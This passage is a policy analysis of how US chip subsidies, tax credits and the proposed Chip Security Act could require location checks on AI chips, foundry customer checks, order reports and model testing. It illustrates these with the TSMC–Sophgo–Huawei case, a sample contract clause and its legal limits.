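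The closest proposals offer companies a benefit other than subsidies in return for better security. rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* would tighten the limit on small shipments to less trusted countries, but let companies export up to 1,700 chips if the government had certified them as "High Security". Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, supports a suggestion by Arnab Datta and Tim Fist to give large data centres easier federal permits if they meet strict cybersecurity requirements.

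Some critics of the CHIPS Act in Congress have wanted fewer conditions. The *CHIPS Improvement Act One Pager* from Senator Tuberville's office argues that the existing terms on hiring, childcare and labour agreements deter companies from applying.

Four kinds of safety term seem possible. The table gives the most that a breach could plausibly cost under present or proposed subsidies.

| Term | Who would accept it | What officials would check | Readiness in 2026 | Cost of a breach |
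|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location checks | AI chip designers | Roughly where a processor is | Software in use; tamper-proof hardware years away | Nothing, unless designers receive subsidies |
| Customer checks | Foundries | Who ordered a chip and who will receive it | In use under export rules | Up to the full grant, $6.6 billion for TSMC |
| Order reports | Foundries, packaging companies and memory makers | Quantities and buyers | Ready | Probably one withheld instalment |
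| Model evaluation and security | AI developers that benefit from a wider tax credit | Test results and protection of model weights | Tests exist, but without an agreed pass mark | Up to $7 billion on a $20 billion data centre |

### Location checks on AI chips

A hardware-enabled mechanism is a feature built into a chip that lets someone verify or limit how or where the chip is used. Such features are already common in other products. The think tank CNAS (2024) gives the example of the iPhone, whose hardware blocks unauthorised apps.

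For AI chips, the simplest version is a location check. A trusted server sends the processor a message and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 2 milliseconds, the chip is at most about 200 kilometres away. Suppose a company says its processors are in southern Malaysia, next to Singapore, but a smuggler has taken them to Shenzhen in China. A server in Singapore would wait at least 26 milliseconds for a reply, because Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres away. The smuggler could not make the chip seem closer than it is, since delaying the reply would only make it seem further away.

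Real networks are slower and less direct than this, so the estimate is rough. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, for an accuracy of about 20 miles at best. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for location checks, puts the accuracy at about 50 miles and says a software update could introduce the checks. Either accuracy would usually be enough to tell whether a chip is in Malaysia or China, but not which of two data centres in the same city it is in.

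Nvidia already has such a tool, Fleet Intelligence, which combines signal delays with data from the servers. It covers more than 100,000 processors (EconoTimes, 2026, *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*). That is far fewer than Nvidia shipped in China alone in the first half of 2026. On 30 November, Nvidia said it would require neoclouds (cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI processors) outside the United States to use the tool (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*).

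A software check gets no response from a chip that is switched off, and an attacker who extracts the chip's secret key could respond from another machine. In an earlier report, CNAS (2024) suggested making chips tamper-evident first, so that inspectors can detect interference, and tamper-proof in later generations. Ansari also considers tamper-evidence the right standard and compares it to nuclear inspections.

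More ambitious mechanisms would control what a chip does. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes processors that perform certain operations only while they hold a valid licence. Another idea is a meter that counts a chip's calculations. In one design that Ansari reviews, 10,000 security blocks would monitor the chip. Each would use up to 40,000 transistors, for a total of at most about 0.5% of the 80 billion in Nvidia's H100, an older AI processor.

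Chip space is therefore a minor problem, but Ansari cites estimates that development would take 18 months to four years and wide deployment another four years. If chip companies began in January 2027, metering would become widespread between mid-2032 and 2035. The ten-year China limit in TSMC's award ends in 2034, so a metering term of the same length might expire just as the technology became useful.

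A CHIPS Act grant is also a poor way to introduce location checks. The leading US chip designers have no awards for plants, and TSMC cannot add a feature to Nvidia's processor on its own. The Commerce Department could only ask TSMC to refuse designs that lacked the feature, which would make TSMC enforce a rule against its largest customers. If Congress extended the tax credit to chip design, as the STAR Act proposes, it could impose the requirement on the designers directly.

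### Foundry checks and the Huawei case

As a condition of its subsidy, a foundry could agree to investigate its customers before making AI chips for them. A failure at TSMC is the best argument for this condition. TSMC stopped supplying Huawei in September 2020 because of US export controls. In October 2024, the research firm TechInsights took apart Huawei's Ascend 910B, an AI processor, and found a TSMC-made die inside. The die matched one that TSMC had made for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer. TSMC stopped deliveries to Sophgo and told the US and Taiwanese governments. Sophgo denied doing any business with Huawei.

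Lennart Heim, then a researcher at RAND, estimated that TSMC had made nearly 3 million of these dies. Huawei's Ascend 910C uses two of them, so 3 million would be enough for 1.5 million processors, more than a year's supply at the rate Huawei shipped AI processors in the first half of 2026. A shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) may have kept Huawei from using all the dies.

Checking Sophgo's name against the Entity List would not have stopped the orders, because the US government did not add the company until January 2025. TSMC needed to ask why a relatively obscure designer wanted so many data centre chips and who would receive them. It could also have compared the design with Huawei's earlier Ascend 910, which TSMC had made before the export controls.

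The Commerce Department responded with a rule in January 2025. A foundry must presume that an advanced logic chip is a restricted AI processor unless it comes from an approved or authorised designer, or a trusted company packages it and confirms that it has fewer than a set number of transistors, generally 30 billion. Foundries therefore already have procedures for checking customers. Ansari judges that similar checks by cloud companies need more work, partly because a customer can split its computing among many providers. Splitting orders for leading-edge chips is much harder, since outside China only TSMC, Samsung and Intel make them.

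A subsidy condition would mainly add a larger penalty. According to press reports in April 2025, TSMC might have to pay $1 billion or more over the Huawei case. US export law allows fines of up to twice the value of a sale, which suggests sales of at least $500 million. At a gross margin of about 60%, TSMC would have earned around $300 million on those sales. If a foundry could lose a grant the size of TSMC's, $6.6 billion, knowingly making such a sale would be profitable on average only if the chance of having to repay the whole grant was below 5%. This is a much stronger deterrent than SK Hynix faces over its Chinese plants. The condition would do less to prevent carelessness, which probably better explains what happened at TSMC.

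The foundry would check only its own customers, but companies further along the supply chain have begun to check theirs. Nvidia now asks neoclouds for lists of their customers before it allocates processors (Faisal, 2026, *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs*). Since 19 November, overseas data centres have also needed a US licence to supply Chinese companies with more than 12 million points of processing performance (a measure from export law), or roughly 760 H100s.

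### Reports of large orders

Foundries could also report large orders of AI chips to the government. This would need no new technology, because TSMC knows how many wafers each designer orders and where they go for packaging. A threshold of 1,000 wafers a year would equal about 30,000 of Nvidia's B300 processors. Officials would learn of an order several months before the chips reached a data centre.

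The United States has tried something similar further along the supply chain. President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which Trump revoked, required reports on computing clusters capable of more than 10²⁰ operations per second, or about 100,000 H100s at the precision that developers commonly used for training. Ansari argues that the order showed such reporting was administratively feasible, but nobody tested whether a company with something to hide would report accurately.

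TSMC's reports would usually show that Nvidia had ordered many wafers, but not whether it planned to sell the processors to OpenAI or to a weather service. They would be mainly useful for spotting a sudden large order from an unfamiliar company. The Sophgo chips, for example, would have taken nearly 40,000 wafers, at about 80 large dies per wafer.

Sastry and colleagues list reporting duties and an international chip registry as options, but warn that such schemes could leak sensitive commercial and strategic information. They recommend leaving out small-scale computing. The CHIPS Act already keeps companies' compliance records confidential, and Congress or the Commerce Department could protect order reports in a similar way.

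The penalty for a late report should be much smaller than the full grant. If the only penalty were losing all $6.6 billion, no Commerce Secretary would impose it for a missing form, and companies would know that. The department could instead withhold one instalment until the company filed the report.

### Duties on AI developers

Only the fourth term would reach the companies that train frontier models, and it would need a new law. Congress could extend the Section 48D tax credit to data centres, as OpenAI asked in 2025, and require developers that benefit to have their models tested and to protect the weights from theft.

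The IRS has no expertise in either task, but Congress could give the technical decision to another agency, as it already does for historic buildings. The National Park Service certifies that an owner has restored a building properly, and the IRS then allows a tax credit. For AI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's model-testing body, could issue the certificate. If a developer later refused a test, CAISI could withdraw the certificate and the IRS would recover the credit.

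CAISI and its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute, already test models under voluntary agreements, but there is no standard for deciding whether a model has passed. A subsidy condition could therefore require a company to take part in tests and fix specified security faults, but could not sensibly punish it for a bad result. Testing each model separately would also be awkward because developers change their models so often. Ball argues for regulating the company as a whole, including its research practices and the models it uses internally.

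The penalty could be the largest of the four, up to $7 billion on a $20 billion data centre, but it would fall on the landlord if the developer rented computing capacity there. Because the landlord could not control whether a tenant accepted testing, it would need a lease that let it recover the money from a tenant who refused.

### What each company can vouch for

TSMC can confirm that it made 30,000 processors for Nvidia and that each has a particular security feature, but it cannot know whether an AI developer using them tested a model for its ability to help someone make a biological weapon. The companies between TSMC and the developer know more, but none of them can verify how a model was trained.

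| Company | What it can check | What it cannot check alone |
|---|---|---|
| Foundry | Chip design, quantity and direct customer | Who finally uses the chip, and for what |
| Chip designer | First buyer and, with suitable software, rough location | The training data and the model's behaviour |
| Cloud company | Customer's identity, hours of use and power consumption | Whether the model is safe |
| AI developer | Training methods, test results and security of the weights | Little of this, though it has a motive to report favourably |

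A cloud company can often tell that a customer is training a model. Ansari cites classifiers that identified AI training with 95% accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic, though nobody has systematically tested them on customers who disguise their work. Even a perfect classifier would show only that training was taking place, not whether it was being done safely, because careful and reckless developers can use electricity in the same pattern.

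Ball lists seven safeguards that rules for frontier AI might encourage, including research on controlling models, monitoring for illicit requests and government tests before release. Only the developer can take primary responsibility for any of them. So location checks, customer checks and order reports are a weak basis for rules on how companies train or test models, though they could help a government find smuggled chips and large computing clusters.

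### A sample clause and how companies might evade it

The customer checks and the order reports are the best fit for an agreement with a foundry. A clause combining them might read:

> The Recipient shall not begin making a covered AI processor until it has identified the customer, the customer's controlling owners and the company that will receive the finished processors. It shall compare each new design with those the Secretary has listed. Each quarter it shall report every customer that has ordered more than 1,000 wafers of covered AI processors in the previous twelve months. These duties apply at all plants, in any country, that belong to the Recipient or to any company under common control with it. If the Recipient knowingly breaches them, the Secretary may withhold or recover up to 10% of the award for each breach.

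A "covered AI processor" would be a logic chip whose finished package contains high-bandwidth memory (HBM) or more than 30 billion transistors. Each breach could cost TSMC up to $660 million, which is painful but small enough that a Secretary might impose it.

| Attempted evasion | Would the clause stop it? |
|---|---|
| A front company orders chips for Huawei | Often, if the design resembles a listed one |
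| Five related companies order 900 wafers each | No, unless the clause adds their orders together |
| A designer divides a processor into smaller dies | Yes, because the definition covers the finished package |
| The foundry moves the order to Taiwan | Yes |
| The foundry moves the order to a joint venture it controls | Yes |
| A buyer resells or rents out the finished processors | No |
| The foundry returns the grant | No |

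The clause uses "common control" because the Expansion Clawback's 80% ownership threshold would miss some joint ventures that a company controls. TSMC owns 70% of its joint venture in Dresden, so the plant would fall outside the affiliated group. That plant makes older chips that are unlikely to matter for frontier AI, but a company could set up a more advanced venture in the same way.

Counting together all customers that share an owner or a design would easily fix the problem of split orders. The word "knowingly" also needs a definition, preferably the one in the Technology Clawback, so that a foundry could not protect itself by asking its customers few questions.

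Resale is harder to prevent, since TSMC doesn't know where a processor goes once its customer has it. Location checks could detect some resales, but the chip's designer would have to build them in. And however the clause is worded, the foundry can escape it if it is willing to give up the award.

### What the law allows

The CHIPS Act lets the Commerce Secretary make agreements "on such terms as the Secretary considers appropriate". That power would probably allow the sample clause in a new award, because keeping advanced chips away from foreign entities of concern closely resembles the act's existing aims. A duty to test AI models would have a weaker connection to a chip plant, so a court might doubt that a general power to negotiate covered it, much as critics doubted the department's authority over childcare.

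Existing agreements are contracts, so changing them normally requires both sides' consent. The Commerce Department has amended some of them, which suggests that consent is not hard to get when the company gains something. For instance, the department could accept a later construction deadline if the company agreed to run checks on its customers. If Congress rewrote the agreements by statute, the government might owe damages. In *United States v. Winstar* (1996), the Supreme Court held the government liable after a new law broke promises regulators had made to savings banks.

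Any condition must also be clear. In *Pennhurst State School and Hospital v. Halderman* (1981), the Supreme Court held that Congress must state conditions on federal grants to states unambiguously, so that a state knows what it is accepting. The Court has since applied similar reasoning to private recipients, including a physical therapy provider in *Cummings v. Premier Rehab Keller* (2022). A duty to "develop AI responsibly" would be open to challenge as too vague. The sample clause is safer because it specifies what a foundry must check and report.

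*Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013) sets a different limit. Congress had required groups that received money to fight HIV and AIDS to adopt a policy opposing prostitution. The Supreme Court struck down the requirement, holding that the government may decide what its money pays for but may not use the money to control a recipient's speech outside the funded programme.

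Customer checks and order reports raise little legal difficulty, since they concern business conduct and factual records. Requiring a developer to test models at a subsidised data centre would probably be lawful too. The legal risk would be much greater if the government required the developer to endorse an official view of AI, or to change what all its models say about politics. In 2020, in a second ruling on the same programme, the Court held that foreign organisations abroad had no such free speech rights, so TSMC's parent company in Taiwan might have less protection than its Arizona subsidiary.

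### How much money is left to condition

In April 2026 the Commerce Department still had roughly $18 billion of its direct funding to pay out. Nearly all of that is committed under signed agreements, and the department has no clear right to withhold an instalment because a company refuses a new safety term. Intel's experience suggests that officials might try anyway, which would do some damage to the government's reputation for keeping agreements.

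Conditions are easier to attach to new awards, but these awards are much smaller. The preliminary agreements of July and October 2026 are worth up to $1.26 billion in total, and none is with a leading maker of AI processors. Congress provided no CHIPS Act money for plants after September 2026.

TSMC's $6.6 billion grant is large enough to pay for the paperwork a safety term would require, but too small to make the company turn away much business. If TSMC hired 100 people to check customers and write reports, at $200,000 each a year, they would cost $200 million over ten years, or 3% of the grant. But suppose the checks also drove away customers worth 1% of TSMC's revenue, which was about $122 billion in 2025. At a 60% gross margin, the company would lose about $730 million a year in gross profit, which would add up to the entire grant in about nine years.

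The tax credit involves far more money, and Congress is already considering whether to renew it. If lawmakers added customer checks to a renewed credit, every foundry that claimed it for a new US plant would have to carry them out, without negotiation. Lawmakers would need to draft the penalty carefully, because recapturing the full credit would be out of proportion to one badly checked order. The IRS would also need another agency to judge the checks.

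### The Chip Security Act as a direct mandate

Congress can also require safety measures without paying anyone to accept them. The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require security mechanisms on advanced AI chips that leave the United States. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) lists several acceptable kinds: regular audits at the buyer's site, certification by an American company that controls the chips, location checks using timed signals, or other methods the Secretary approves.

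The bill has not become law, but it came much closer on 3 December 2026, when Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach it and two other chip bills to the annual defence bill. His was the last approval needed, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century. Before Scott's decision, the head of an advocacy group told Marketplace there was up to a 65% chance that at least a couple of the chip measures would pass (*The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales*, 2026).

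| | Subsidy condition | Chip Security Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Companies that accept the money | Anyone exporting covered chips |
| Which chips | Any that the agreement covers | Chips sent to or moved within foreign countries |
| Way out | Decline or repay the subsidy | None, apart from not exporting |
| How it changes | By agreement | By a new law |
| When it starts | When the company signs | Within a year of becoming law |

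The direct mandate is clearly better than a subsidy condition for requiring location checks. It would bind Nvidia and AMD, which have no plant subsidies to lose, and a company could not avoid it by returning a grant. It would not cover processors that stay in the United States, where the leading American developers do much of their training, but smuggling is less of a concern there.

Chipmakers dispute whether the law would be practical. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, said Nvidia's staff had privately told him they could meet the requirements, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia did not confirm this, but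 its decision to require Fleet Intelligence abroad makes the claim of infeasibility hard to believe, at least for software checks.

Others think the bill is too weak. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that "periodic" inspections need not be random. A smuggler who knows when the inspectors are coming could borrow processors to fill the empty racks. Rehman, who has no legal training, also objects that the March 2026 version gives the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the requirement. The department could address both objections by ordering surprise inspections and acting early.

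### Would safety terms make chips less secure?

Ball accepts that chips are easier to control than software, but argues that compute governance "simply is not suitable" for most domestic AI rules. Governments have used it mainly to deny chips to rivals, and it would make no sense to deny them to the domestic economy. To police how Americans use AI, a chip would have to examine the calculations running on it. Ball regards this as at best a government-mandated security hole and at worst a means of surveillance. Chinese hackers, for example, broke into American telephone networks partly through systems that the law required for police wiretaps.

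This is a strong argument against chips that inspect their users' work. It applies much less to a location check, which needs only a timed reply, and hardly at all to a foundry's customer records. Ball also supports giving data centres easier permits in exchange for meeting cybersecurity requirements, an arrangement very close to a subsidy condition.

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* warns that the Senate bill's study of ways to change how illegally acquired chips work could lead to a kill switch, a feature for disabling a chip remotely. If a hospital relied on such a chip, a mistaken shutdown could kill patients. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund replies that the bill's text forbids interpreting it as requiring a kill switch. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* adds that the draft defers more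 invasive measures until after a feasibility study. The bill therefore would not impose a kill switch, but the study could lead to a later law that did.

### Would companies move production elsewhere?

A chipmaker could avoid a condition by making AI chips in plants that receive no subsidy. If a safety clause covered only TSMC's Phoenix site, the company could fill sensitive orders in Taiwan. The sample clause prevents this by covering the whole corporate group, as the Expansion Clawback does.

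Customers could also move to another foundry. They have few alternatives now, since TSMC, Samsung and Intel all have CHIPS Act awards. The main exception is SMIC in China, which has little reason to refuse a Chinese customer. Japan's Rapidus could become another alternative if it succeeds. The Commerce Department would therefore need similar terms with all three award recipients, and preferably an agreement with Japan.

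Over time, strict terms give other countries a reason to develop their own supply of chips. Ball expects China to develop a complete alternative eventually, after which controls on American chips would lose their effect abroad. Ansari warns that a few companies may stop dominating chipmaking at about the time the more advanced mechanisms are ready. This favours checks that foundries can begin now over a metering system that might arrive in 2035.

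### Would governments use the leverage for other purposes?

A government that can demand safety measures in return for money can also demand that a company remove them. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon shows how this could happen. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. On 25 September 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the designation two to one, accepting that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. A court in California had earlier found a parallel designation to be unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech, as the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explained in November.

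The case concerned military purchasing, so it doesn't settle what the Commerce Department may put in a subsidy agreement. But officials could use the same method with subsidies. If they could take back an AI developer's $7 billion in tax credits on vague safety grounds, they could threaten to do so unless the developer dropped its limits on military use, and they could call the demand a security requirement.

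Congress could reduce this risk by writing the duties into the statute, limiting them to specified tests and security measures, and having technical staff decide whether companies have complied. It should also let companies challenge a finding in court before they have to repay. Congress largely barred such challenges under the Expansion Clawback.
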